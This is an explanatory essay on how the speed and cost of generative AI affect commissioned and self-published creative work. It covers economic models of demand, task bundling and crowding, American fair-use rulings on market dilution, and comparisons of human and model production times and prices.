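# The speed and cost of generative AI in illustration, writing and design, and its effects on creative work

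## Creative commissions and the claim about speed

Generative AI is software that drafts new text, images or layouts within seconds or minutes from a written description, called a prompt. Since 2022 anyone with a web browser has been able to use it to make the kinds of things that illustrators, writers and designers sell, such as book covers, advertising copy, logos and pictures for newsletters. Many people in those trades expect it to take their work, and one reason they give is that a person needs hours or days to produce a comparable draft. It is hard to establish whether speed decides who gets the work, because creative work reaches its buyers by several routes and making the picture or the paragraph is only one step in delivering it.

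### How clients buy creative work

Some creative workers are employees of publishers, agencies or marketing departments, and earn a salary rather than a fee for each piece. This is the usual arrangement for designers but much less so for writers and illustrators. In the United States, self-employed people held 63 per cent of the roughly 135,400 writing jobs in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors*. The bureau's *Craft and Fine Artists* gives 57 per cent for craft and fine artists, the category that includes illustrators. Among designers the share was only about a fifth in 2022, according to figures in the National Endowment for the Arts' *Arts Employment by Organization Type* (2025). A fall in demand would therefore show up as fewer commissions for illustrators and writers, and as lay-offs or unfilled posts for designers. The bureau's wage figures exclude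 the self-employed, so they could miss a slump in freelance work.

In a commission, a client hires an outsider to make one piece of work. An illustrator's client usually buys permission to use the picture. The British Copyright Council's *Illustrations* explains that illustrators generally keep the copyright and license a defined use for a set period and territory. Jon Cockley, co-founder of the illustration agency Handsome Frank, described to Creative Boom a book cover that a publisher first licensed for the British hardback alone. The book sold well, and the illustrator collected further fees for the paperback and audiobook, then for the American, German, Spanish and Polish markets. A client who generates a cover with AI may therefore deprive an illustrator of more than one fee. Freelance writers sell to publishers, news organisations and advertising agencies, sometimes for a single article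 and sometimes for a regular column or newsletter. They may be paid a lump sum, a royalty on each sale, or an advance that the royalties must first repay.

Smaller jobs, such as a single logo or product description, often go through freelance marketplaces like Upwork and Fiverr. A client posts a short description of the job and freelancers bid on it, or the client picks a fixed-price package from a seller's page. Buyer and seller are usually strangers. These sites record what clients ask for and what they pay, which makes them attractive to economists.

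A client can also license an existing picture from a stock library instead of commissioning one. AIGA's *Use of illustrations* (2024), guidance from the American professional association for design, says the fee for either stock or original work should depend on how the client uses the picture and how exclusively. It also warns that stock, though convenient, does not always serve the creative process. Many libraries sell subscriptions, charging a monthly fee for an allowance of downloads, and some design studios similarly charge a flat monthly rate for a steady flow of requests.

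### From brief to accepted artwork

A commission starts with a brief, which sets out the work's purpose, audience, format, deadline and budget. *A Guide to Commissioning Illustration*, by the agency Dutch Uncle, divides the work that follows into a sketch, a refined sketch and final artwork. The illustrator deals mostly with an art director, who is responsible for the look of a publication or campaign. *Illustration Process* (2022), a set of teaching slides from City Tech, describes the final picture as the result of collaboration between the illustrator and the art director.

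In a hypothetical commission, a magazine's art director sends an illustrator a brief on Monday for a picture to go with an article about sleep. The illustrator returns three rough sketches on Wednesday. The art director likes one, but the editor is travelling and doesn't reply until Friday, when he asks for a different figure in the bed. The illustrator sends a revised sketch the next Monday, and the editor approves it on Tuesday. The finished picture arrives on Thursday, the art director asks for a darker background, and she accepts the new version on Friday. The commission takes ten working days, during which the illustrator spends perhaps fourteen hours drawing.

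Generation time is the time a model takes to produce an output after a request. Turnaround is the time from the client's brief to accepted work, including all the checking, deciding and revising. A generator that needed one minute would remove the fourteen hours of drawing, and perhaps the wait for the illustrator to be free, but not the wait for the travelling editor's reply. It would also add some review time, which is the time a competent person needs to judge whether an output is good enough to use.

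But a generator can also remove whole stages of a commission. A café owner who wants a picture for a menu, and needs nobody else's approval, can type a prompt, look at four images and be finished in ten minutes, without a contract or sketches. The time saved depends on how many people must agree and how exact their requirements are.

Turnaround times for illustration vary widely even without AI. Dutch Uncle reports that illustrators complete some editorial commissions overnight, that many projects go through the sketch and refinement stages in one to three weeks, and that film posters and detailed maps often take several weeks. Picture books take longer still. *The Commissioning Process (Part 1)* (2018), an interview with two people who design and art-direct children's books, gives an estimate of two to six months for the rough sketches alone.

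The *Illustrator Commissioner Agreement*, a template contract under English law from Britain's Association of Illustrators (AOI), sets separate due dates for roughs, amends and final artwork, and bases the cancellation fee on the stage reached. A client who cancels before the roughs owes 25 per cent of the commission fee, rising to 33 per cent at the amends stage and the whole fee at the final stage. A client who finds the final artwork unsatisfactory can reject it and pay 60 per cent. The illustrator is therefore paid something for time set aside and ideas tried, even if the picture is never finished. In *Advice for new graduate freelance illustrators*, the illustrator Rod Hunt considers one or two rounds of roughs reasonable, with only minor changes to the final artwork. A client using an image generator has no such limit and can keep asking for new versions, which is convenient but can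 also waste hours.

Writing and design commissions work in much the same way. Writers send drafts to editors and clients, then revise or rewrite sections in response. Designers fit pictures and words into a layout or a brand's existing look, so changing one part can mean reworking several others.

### What a generator does with a prompt

A text generator is trained on a very large body of writing to predict what text is likely to come next. Given a prompt, it adds one likely piece of text at a time until the answer is complete. For its chatbot ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) trained such a model further on conversations that people had written and on people's rankings of alternative replies. Users could ask the chatbot for revisions, such as a shorter version or a warmer tone. OpenAI reported that the model sometimes wrote plausible but false answers, and that it usually guessed what an ambiguous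 request meant when ideally it would have asked. A copywriter with a vague brief would normally call the client. Guessing produces a first draft sooner, but the final version may take longer.

Many image generators start from random visual noise and alter it step by step until it resembles the prompt, which is how NovelAI's *Image Generation* describes its own models. These generators learned to connect words with pictures from huge numbers of captioned images. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 returned four images for each prompt, and the user could pick one, edit it or ask for variations.

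Later studies compare the months before and after particular launches, so the dates matter.

| Tool | Launch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | Preview April 2022; beta 20 July 2022; open to all 28 September 2022 | Images |
| Midjourney | Open beta 12 July 2022 | Images |
| NovelAI's image generator | 3 October 2022 | Images, notably in anime styles |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Text |
| GPT-4o's image feature | 25 March 2025 | Images, refined in conversation |

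DALL-E 2 has three possible starting dates, and the choice between them matters. In April, only a limited group had access. In July, OpenAI began inviting a million people to the beta and gave users the right to sell their images (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). Users were already planning illustrations for children's books, art for newsletters and storyboards for films, which illustrators are paid to make. The waiting list ended on 28 September (Silicon Republic, *DALL-E is now available to everyone without a waitlist*, 2022). OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reports that by then more than 1.5 million users were making over two million images a day.

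NovelAI, until then a storytelling service, added an image generator five days later. Nieman Lab reported that NovelAI had to pause the service for emergency maintenance, and that the generator's ability to imitate anime caused an outcry in Japan.

The 2025 feature let users make images inside the chatbot, so they could keep a character and change the scene by asking. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), the feature's more detailed pictures took longer, often up to a minute. OpenAI evidently judged that people would wait a little for an image closer to what they had asked for. By November 2026, OpenAI's image model had reached version 2.6 and Midjourney version 8.2. A study of clients in 2022 or 2023 measures their response to much weaker tools.

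### The claim in its strong form

In the Los Angeles Times op-ed *Beware a world where artists are replaced by robots. It’s starting now* (21 December 2022), the artist and writer Molly Crabapple argued against image generators, which she wrote are "faster and cheaper than any human can be". She granted that the pictures had faults, including extra fingers and a certain soullessness, but pointed out that clients were already using them for book covers and editorial illustration, which many illustrators relied on for income. Since "no human illustrator can work fast enough or cheap enough to compete", she predicted that only a tiny elite would survive, as a status symbol, and that the only other work left would be cleaning up the noses on generated faces. Six months later, in Marketplace's *Artists warn of the harm AI-generated illustrations can do to their careers* (2023), she feared for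 the survival of illustrated journalism, the form in which she had made her name.

Much of the op-ed is about a different complaint, that AI companies trained their models on artists' pictures without consent or payment. That complaint does not depend on how fast the models produce images.

The op-ed appeared less than three months after DALL-E 2 opened to everyone, so its forecast about jobs could rest on very little experience. To test it, one has to take apart three claims that it runs together:

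1. AI is faster than people at creative work.
2. Speed, more than quality or price, wins the work.
3. Human creators lose income as a result.

AI seems clearly faster if speed means generation time. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025), a study of how the media write about AI and art, recounts that when Cosmopolitan ran an AI-generated cover in 2022, the magazine announced that it had taken only 20 seconds to make. That figure covers only generation and leaves out any time people spent deciding what the cover should show, wording the prompts and choosing among the results. Whether AI shortens the whole turnaround has to be judged job by job.

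Whether speed wins the work is the hardest of the three to settle, because generators differ from illustrators in many other ways, including costing less and sparing the client a negotiation over licences. A clean test would have clients choose between offers that differed only in delivery date. Stock libraries give some reason to doubt that speed alone is enough. For years before 2022, clients could download a finished picture in minutes, yet they went on commissioning illustrators. Stock pictures often did not fit the brief. A generator quickly produces a picture in response to the brief, so the combination of speed and tailoring may be decisive.

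The claim about income depends on how clients use the tool. AI is a substitute when clients use it for work they would otherwise have bought from a person, and a complement when it makes that person's remaining work more valuable. Crabapple expects substitution almost everywhere. Dutch Uncle describes something closer to a complement, in which clients may use generated images for mood boards and early visual ideas, and an illustrator then makes the final artwork. The agency has an obvious interest in that division of labour because it earns its money by selling illustrators' work, but it could still happen. The same tool could also replace the newsletter picture while helping with the advertising campaign.

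A fall in illustrators' income after 2022 would not by itself prove that generative AI caused it. Crabapple herself writes that illustrators' wages had not risen for decades, so some of any fall would have happened anyway.

### Separating AI from everything else

Economists commonly deal with this problem through difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group over the same period. Suppose a freelance website records these monthly job postings (the numbers are invented):

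| Type of job | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriting (exposed) | 1,000 | 850 | −15% |
| Event photography (less exposed) | 400 | 380 | −5% |

Photography jobs fell too, by 5 per cent, even though ChatGPT cannot take photographs. If that fall reflects a general slowdown, copywriting would have lost about 50 of its 150 missing jobs without ChatGPT. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is the remaining ten percentage points, or about 100 jobs a month.

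The conclusion depends on the assumption that, without ChatGPT, the two kinds of work would have moved in parallel. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers check whether the two moved together in the months before the launch. This helps, but an advertising slump that began in the same month as the launch would still look like an effect of AI.

ChatGPT can also affect the comparison group indirectly. Suppose clients who saved money on copy spent some of it on 12 extra photography jobs. Without ChatGPT, photography jobs would have fallen to 368, a drop of 8 per cent, and the true effect on copywriting would be seven percentage points rather than ten.

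Even a perfect estimate of the launch's effect would not separate ChatGPT's speed from its price and quality, because it was fast, free to use and fairly competent from the first day. A ten-point fall in copywriting jobs would be good evidence of substitution, but the data would not show whether clients switched to meet a deadline or to save the fee.

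## When faster production takes work from people, in theory

A tool that halves the time a picture takes could halve the work available to illustrators. The same tool could also make pictures so cheap that clients order three times as many, which would leave illustrators busier than before. Which outcome follows depends on how buyers respond to a lower price, how much of the job the tool leaves untouched, whether clients can buy that part separately, and how many new works compete for the same audience.

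### Assistance

In the simplest case, the tool helps a person but cannot do the job alone. Suppose the illustrators in a city sell 100 menu pictures a year and each takes ten hours, for a total of 1,000 hours of work. A new tool cuts the time to five hours per picture, and competition forces the illustrators to halve their price. The number of extra pictures they sell depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent.

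Call the elasticity e, and assume it is the same at every price. If hours per piece fall by a factor s and the price falls in step, clients buy s^e times as many pieces. Each piece needs only 1/s of the old hours, so total human hours change by a factor of s^e × 1/s, or s^(e−1). With s = 2, the illustrators' year looks like this:

| Elasticity (e) | Pictures sold | Total hours | Change in hours |
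|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 707 | −29% |
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 | none |
| 1.5 | 283 | 1,414 | +41% |

A faster tool makes the change in hours worked larger but does not alter its direction. If pictures took a tenth of the time, hours would fall by 68 per cent at a demand elasticity of 0.5 and more than triple at 1.5. Molly Crabapple argues that illustrators will lose because they are slow, but this follows only if demand is inelastic or clients stop using illustrators altogether.

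Measured gains from AI have mostly been smaller than a doubling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, reports productivity gains of 15 to 30 per cent in most workplace experiments, across many kinds of job. A 30 per cent gain would cut hours by 12 per cent at the lower elasticity and raise them by 14 per cent at the higher one.

The elasticity of demand probably varies a great deal within illustration. A publisher needs only one cover per edition, so lower prices would not lead it to buy many more. A small business that has never commissioned a picture, such as a café, might buy several for its menus at a tenth of today's price. Even there, demand must eventually stop growing because a café needs only a limited number of menus, and the formula becomes unreliable for very large price cuts.

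The formula also assumes that clients get the whole saving. If the illustrators halved the hours they spent on each picture but cut their price by only a quarter, then at an elasticity of 1.5 they would sell 54 per cent more pictures. Their total hours would fall by 23 per cent, but their income would rise by 15 per cent. A study of this case would therefore show a loss or a gain depending on whether it measured only hours or only earnings.

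### Replacement

Faster production can also increase demand for workers. Economists call this kind of effect the Jevons paradox, after an observation from 1865 that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) applies the paradox to jobs. Demand for an occupation grows if buyers respond strongly to price, as the paradox requires, and if technology is also a poor substitute for the human part of the work.

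Without that second condition, extra demand may not create more work for people. Suppose 30 of the 100 menu clients switch to an image generator and never hire an illustrator again. The illustrators lose 300 of their 1,000 hours of work, however many pictures those clients generate.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can fill positions with either humans or AI workers. When the elasticity of demand was 1.5, human unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, although the assistance formula would predict more work for people at that elasticity. The rise shrank to 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 points at 8, because firms then grew enough to employ both. These results come from an invented labour market and aren't forecasts for illustration, but they suggest that demand must grow far more to keep people employed when AI can take the new positions.

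In the low-elasticity runs, reduced hiring accounted for more of the lost human jobs than lay-offs did. For freelance illustrators, a similar loss would mostly mean fewer new commissions.

As the tools improve, they can also go from assisting workers in a trade to replacing them. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models firms that use no AI until its productivity reaches a first threshold, then use a mixture of AI and people, and beyond a second threshold stop using the replaceable workers in final production. The economist Luis Garicano compares AI below such a threshold to cruise control and AI above it to autonomous driving, according to the summary of his talk in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026). If he is right, a study that found illustrators benefited from the tools of 2023 would be weak evidence about the effects of the tools of 2026.

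### Bottlenecks

An illustrator might spend 40 hours on a book cover: 24 drawing and 16 reading the manuscript, talking to the art director, choosing between ideas and making changes. If AI makes the drawing 100 times faster, it takes about 14 minutes instead of 24 hours. The whole job still takes a little over 16 hours, so it is only about 2.5 times faster.

This is Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a share p of the work becomes k times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k) times faster. Here p is 0.6 and k is 100. Even an instantaneous generator would make the whole only 2.5 times faster, so cutting the time for a draft from a minute to a second gains almost nothing. Review time reduces the gain further, and some later tests measure that time. With four hours of checking and repair, this commission would be completed only about twice as fast.

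The correct input to the elasticity formula is therefore the speed-up of the whole job, about 2.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, human hours on such covers would fall by 36 per cent. Using the generator's own speed-up of 100 instead would give a predicted fall of 90 per cent.

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the same idea more optimistically. He suggested that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10 per cent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, points out that the job might instead shrink and employ fewer people. Under the formulas, automating 90 per cent of the hours makes the job up to ten times faster, so clients would have to buy up to ten times as much to keep everyone fully occupied.

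People could also put more time into the tasks that remain. Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that when the quality of a service depends on several essential tasks, a worker freed from one can do the others better. An illustrator who no longer spends three days painting might spend one of those days finding a better idea for the cover. This helps her only if the client will pay for the better idea.

Bottlenecks protect human work only if the 16 hours remain necessary, and some clients will happily do without them, like the café owner who picks one image out of four. Some slow steps also earn the illustrator nothing, such as a week spent waiting for a travelling editor.

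### Taking one task out of a job

Economists often treat a job as a collection of tasks. In a framework that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out in 2019, automation displaces workers from existing tasks, while innovation can create new tasks that people do better than machines. This framework alone is not enough to predict what happens to an illustrator when AI takes over the drawing. She might direct the generator and still sell the finished cover, or the client might run the generator and pay her only for corrections.

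Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that the outcome depends on the cost of separating a job's tasks. In their model, a job has two tasks. AI can either assist with one while the worker keeps both, or do it alone while a person does the other. In a weak bundle, the tasks can be separated at low cost. AI narrows such a job, and the worker loses out if demand for the product is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, the tasks cannot be separated at low cost, so AI improves the worker's performance without removing her.

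Suppose a copywriter charges £50 an hour for a product page and spends two hours interviewing the client's engineers and six hours writing, for a total of £400. The client could pay her £100 for the interviews alone and have a chatbot do the writing, but someone at the client's office would then have to turn her notes into prompts and check the result. If that hand-over costs £80, the client saves £220 by splitting the job. If the page belongs to a campaign with a delicate tone, the chatbot is just as fast, but the hand-over might cost £320, and the client would then do better to leave the whole job with the copywriter.

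The copywriter can respond by using the chatbot herself. If that cut her time to four hours and her price to £200, the client would save only £20 by splitting even the easy job. She would keep the client but earn half as much from the page.

In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives three reasons why tasks stay together in one job, and all three apply to creative work. Clients cannot always say in advance what they will need. An editor may change his mind after seeing a sketch, for example. Doing one task can also improve another, so an illustrator who has read the manuscript will probably draw a better cover. Finally, when several people contribute to one result, it is hard to tell who caused a failure, so clients value having one person responsible for the result.

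His examples come from outside the arts. Employment of American travel agents is more than 60 per cent below its dot-com peak, because customers could easily separate booking from advice. The remaining agents have moved upmarket, and their average weekly earnings rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. A 2013 study gave accountants a 94 per cent chance of automation, but the United States now has 1.6 million of them, and official projections show further growth while bookkeeping clerks decline. These outcomes would have been harder to predict than they are to explain now. According to the summary of Garicano's talk, good research on which bundles will survive is lacking.

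*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that AI can make jobs either narrower or broader. When AI carries out several consecutive tasks, the worker needs only the skill to verify the final result, which makes it cheaper for one person to handle more of the work. But if handing work over also becomes cheaper, firms have reason to divide it into smaller jobs. Crabapple's image of artists reduced to cleaning up the noses on generated faces describes a very narrow job, while a designer who uses generators to produce an entire campaign alone has a very broad one.

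Automation can move pay and employment in different directions. Gans describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who ask whether automation removes the expert or the inexpert part of an occupation. Automating an accounting clerk's routine entries leaves harder work that fewer people can do, so wages can rise while jobs disappear. Illustration may be closer to the opposite case, because drawing well takes years to learn. If a client needs only someone with decent taste to choose and correct generated pictures, many more people can compete for the job, and fees could fall while employment holds up.

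Beginners may be especially at risk. Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) shows that a strong bundle of tasks can preserve the most expert job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. A design studio might keep its art director but stop hiring juniors to prepare variations for her.

### Crowding

Crowding out happens when human creators sell less, are seen less or stop publishing because generated works compete with theirs. A novelist who publishes her own books has no client to lose, but she can still lose sales this way, because readers have limited time and money and online shops can show only so many titles on a page.

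Suppose readers buy 100,000 romance novels a year from 1,000 human authors with one book each, an average of 100 copies per book. Then 10,000 generated novels appear, each only a tenth as likely to attract a buyer as a human one. If readers still buy 100,000 novels in total, the generated books take half the sales, and average sales of the human books fall to 50 copies.

That result assumes that total sales stay fixed and that every human author is equally exposed to the competition. If the new books brought in enough readers to raise total sales to 150,000, the human authors would sell 75 copies each. A shop that ranked weak books low would protect human authors better, and readers who search for a favourite author by name might never see the generated titles. The calculation describes finished works that compete for an audience, as on Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists post illustrations,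 so it does not apply directly to commissions.

Speed matters more directly here than in commissioned work. Someone who takes six months to write a novel cannot publish hundreds a year, however little they charge.

### Market dilution in the American courts

Market dilution is the legal version of the crowding argument. It holds that large numbers of generated works lower the value of human works of the same kind, even if the generated works do not copy them. In the United States, the argument arises in disputes over whether AI companies' copying of huge numbers of books to train their models was fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors to decide this, and the fourth is the copying's effect on the market for the copied work. If dilution counts as such an effect, the companies are more likely to need licences.

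The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025, concluded that sales lost to competing AI-generated works should count as market harm in deciding fair use. The office acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory", but it saw a serious risk in the "speed and scale" at which AI generates content. For example, thousands of generated romance novels would probably reduce sales of the human novels used in training. The office added that audiences would have more trouble finding an author's work, and that generated songs could drain music platforms' royalty pools. It cited a man whom prosecutors had charged with collecting more than $10 million by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. His case shows that someone can divert a royalty pool, but because the streams were fraudulent, it is weak evidence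 of what listeners want to hear.

Companies that had written to the office disagreed. Meta accepted that generated works might compete with human ones of the same type, but argued that the fourth factor concerns substitutes for a particular work. Scenario, an AI company, warned that a broader reading could effectively ban the technology. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025), the Trump administration dismissed the Librarian of Congress the day before the report came out and reportedly dismissed the head of the Copyright Office the day after.

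Within weeks, two federal judges in California reached opposite views on dilution. On 23 June 2025, in Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on copyrighted books was fair use, but he let the authors' claim over pirated copies proceed (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models*, 2025). He compared the authors' complaint about competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. He thought copyright law does not protect authors from this kind of competition.

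Judge Vince Chhabria answered him two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He called the analogy inapt because a single person can use a language model to generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time and with far less creativity. He reasoned that courts had little cause to consider dilution in earlier fair use cases, where one new work could do only slight harm to an older one of the same type, but that they do have cause when a technology can generate millions of works.

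Chhabria expected the harm to be uneven. Generated books would hardly affect sales of Agatha Christie, he wrote, but they could stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He thought news articles and gardening guides were more vulnerable than most novels, since readers mainly want information from them, and typical romance and spy novels were more vulnerable than literary classics. He also expected image generators to greatly affect the market for pictures. He acknowledged that these predictions came from his general understanding of the technology. The parties had not proved them.

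But Chhabria ruled for Meta. The thirteen authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint, and their evidence was limited to a brief discussion by an expert who cited reports of AI-generated books flooding Amazon. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales soon after Meta released its model Llama 3. Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama could write such books, whether those on Amazon competed with the authors' books, and how many sales they took. He also asked how the threat would differ if developers could not copy the authors' books.

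That comparison would be hard for any economist to make. A study might show convincingly that generated novels had reduced sales of human ones, but it would still have to estimate how well a model trained without the copyrighted books could have written such novels. Chhabria presumed that this model would write worse, and the record contained evidence that books improve a model's long-form writing, but nobody had estimated how many lost sales resulted from that difference.

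The theory was still unsettled at the start of December 2026. On 29 September, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected a fair use defence by Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up sued by the publisher Thomson Reuters, according to *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Madigan writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers expected others to test its reasoning in such cases soon.

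A more direct test may come in New York, where news publishers and authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Kang (2026) reports in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that outside groups have filed 56 briefs, at least 44 of which discuss dilution. The Association of American Publishers warned of losing both revenue and visibility. Kang's own organisation, the Authors Alliance, called dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that Bridgerton's author has no right to block rival romance novels that do not infringe her copyright. Many opponents of the dilution argument could accept that dilution happens and still deny that copyright law should prevent it, so a ruling for OpenAI would not show that authors' sales were unharmed.

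### When speed matters apart from price

In the commission examples, AI threatened human work mainly by offering a cheaper alternative. Speed and price are hard to separate because a creator's fee mostly pays for time, though a licence for wider use can add to it. For example, an illustrator who charges £50 an hour and needs ten hours is both slower and more expensive than an image generator.

One way to separate them is to imagine that she offers to do the picture for free and deliver it on Thursday. A client who accepts was trying to save money. If he still prefers the generator, he may need the picture sooner, or he may want something else from it, such as control over the result.

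Speed is most clearly valuable when a client has a deadline. A picture for a news story that breaks at noon may be worth £300 to the editor at three o'clock and nothing the next morning, so an illustrator who could not finish until then would lose the commission however little they charged. But some illustrators already complete editorial commissions overnight, so the generator's speed gives it an exclusive advantage only when the client cannot wait until morning. That is often true of topical jokes, social media posts and pictures for breaking news, but almost never of picture books.

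Speed can also change how a client works. Someone choosing an advertisement might want to see 50 versions, and at an hour each a designer would need more than a week. Fifty hours of work is expensive, but hiring 50 designers at once wouldn't solve the other problem, which is that the client may not know what to ask for in the second version until he has seen the first. A generator lets him reject one version and try another the same morning. The benefit is greatest when he can judge each version at a glance, and much smaller when a legal department has to review every one.

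Theory therefore gives little reason to think that clients with ordinary commissions and comfortable deadlines would prefer a picture made in a minute to the same picture made in a day at the same price.

### Predictions that data can test

These mechanisms imply different patterns in the records of jobs, fees and sales.

| Mechanism | What the data should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
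| Assistance | Clients buy more pieces from people as fees fall, and human hours rise where demand is elastic | Clients use more pictures while commissioning fewer |
| Bottlenecks | Short, simple jobs lose most; jobs with many revisions or a need for consistency lose less | Equal losses in one-off pictures and in long illustrated series |
| Separable tasks | Clients stop buying drafts on their own but still buy whole projects; some new jobs consist only of correction | Losses unrelated to how easily clients can divide the work |
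| Crowding | Little-known creators lose sales or views, while famous ones hold steady | No loss where generated works are most numerous |
| Speed itself | Urgent jobs lose more than equally simple and cheap jobs without a deadline | Similar losses whatever the deadline |

Several of these patterns could have more than one cause. Short jobs also tend to be cheap, and their buyers may care less about quality, so bottlenecks, price and low standards could explain a large loss of such jobs equally well. For example, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025, while video and animation gained ground. This could be because a blog post separates easily from other work and an animation does not, or because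 chatbots in those years were better at writing than at animation.

The prediction about urgent jobs is the most useful for judging Crabapple's claim, and testing it requires data on deadlines as well as fees. Changes in the tools could provide another test. OpenAI's 2025 image feature was slower than earlier generators but followed instructions more closely. If clients choose mainly by speed, it should have taken less work from illustrators than its faster predecessors.

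## Raw time and price of a text, an image and a design

Molly Crabapple claims that generators are faster and cheaper than people. The simplest way to check this is to compare how long a person and a model take to make the same thing, and how much each version costs. This section uses a 1,000-word article, an editorial illustration and a simple logo as examples.

### An early estimate, made to measure carbon

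*The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) compares how much greenhouse gas a person and an AI model each cause when producing a page or a picture. This required estimating how long each takes. The first version appeared in March 2023, so the paper covers the language models ChatGPT and BLOOM and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

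The researchers took their human writing speed, 300 words an hour, from a magazine article that gave it as Mark Twain's output and as typical of authors. At that pace, a person needs 50 minutes to write a 250-word page. The researchers timed ChatGPT at 4.4 seconds for 292 words, or 3.8 seconds a page, which is about 790 times as fast.

For illustration, they divided an average project price of $200 by an average rate of $62.50 an hour and got 3.2 hours. They estimated Midjourney's time, rather than measuring it, from its chief executive's statement that an image took perhaps five, ten or fifty quadrillion operations. They used the highest figure, which a common Nvidia chip would need 40 seconds to carry out, so the illustrator takes 288 times as long. With the lowest figure, the image takes four seconds and the illustrator takes 2,880 times as long.

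The paper converts hours into carbon by assigning each person an hourly share of their country's emissions per head. For an American, this is about 1.7 kilograms an hour, or 1,400 grams for a page and 5,500 for a picture. The paper estimates 2.2 grams for a ChatGPT query, most of it a share of the emissions from training. It concludes that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page and 310 to 2,900 times less per image. The low ends of these ranges are for a writer or illustrator in India. The image ratios follow from the quoted figures, but the writing ratios do not quite match them. The paper gives a ratio of 1,100 for an American writer compared with ChatGPT, but 1,400 divided by 2.2 is about 640.

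The paper was controversial before a journal had accepted it. Tomlinson told UC Irvine (2023), his university, that the right comparison was with a human collaborator: "If you compare it to a word processor, it's a train wreck." VentureBeat's *How much energy does AI use compared to humans?* covered a debate among AI researchers about how hard such accounting is. One weakness of the comparison is that an illustrator who loses a commission still eats and heats her flat, so most of the emissions the paper assigns to her picture happen anyway. In software, AI may even emit more than people do. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) cites earlier work by the same research group in which language models probably emitted about ten times as much as manual development on comparable tasks.

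The time estimates do not depend on the carbon accounting, but they have other problems. Mark Twain's pace includes writing sentences but not interviews or research. The 3.2-hour estimate is based on the assumption that an illustrator's fee pays only for time, although part of it usually pays for a licence. It is also an average price divided by an average rate, which may not equal the average number of hours because expensive illustrators may get larger projects.

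### Prices and generation times in late 2026

Companies that sell access to text models charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 1,000-word article is roughly 1,333 tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices. With a 500-token brief, the article costs 0.4 cents for input and 5.3 cents for output. On GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest text model in OpenAI's September list, it would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

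Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, measured GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of 6.2, at 71 tokens a second and found that its answer began after about 2.5 seconds on the lowest effort setting. At those speeds the article takes 21 seconds. Many models can also reason at length before they answer, and customers pay for that hidden text as output. If a model produced 5,000 tokens of reasoning first, the article would take about 70 seconds longer and cost 20 cents more.

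The early-2023 ChatGPT that Tomlinson and colleagues timed would have produced 1,000 words in 15 seconds. A leading model of late 2026 is slightly slower but writes far better. Developers evidently put quality ahead of speed, as OpenAI did with its slower image feature of 2025.

Image prices vary more. OpenAI charges $30 per million tokens of image output, so the 823-token example picture in its image guide for its newest models, GPT-Image-2.6, costs 2.5 cents. The September version of the guide lists square pictures from the older GPT Image 2 at 0.6 cents in low quality and 21 cents in high quality. In August Google charged 6.7 cents for a standard picture from its Nano Banana 2 model and 15 cents for one in 4K.

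The software developer Meow Apps (2026) found that Flare, the faster version of GPT-Image-2.6, took about nine seconds per image. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* gives four to six seconds for Google's model. But OpenAI warns that complex prompts may take up to two minutes. Everypixel's *GPT Image 2.0 Production Benchmark* (2026) recorded 40 to 90 seconds for a model released earlier in the year.

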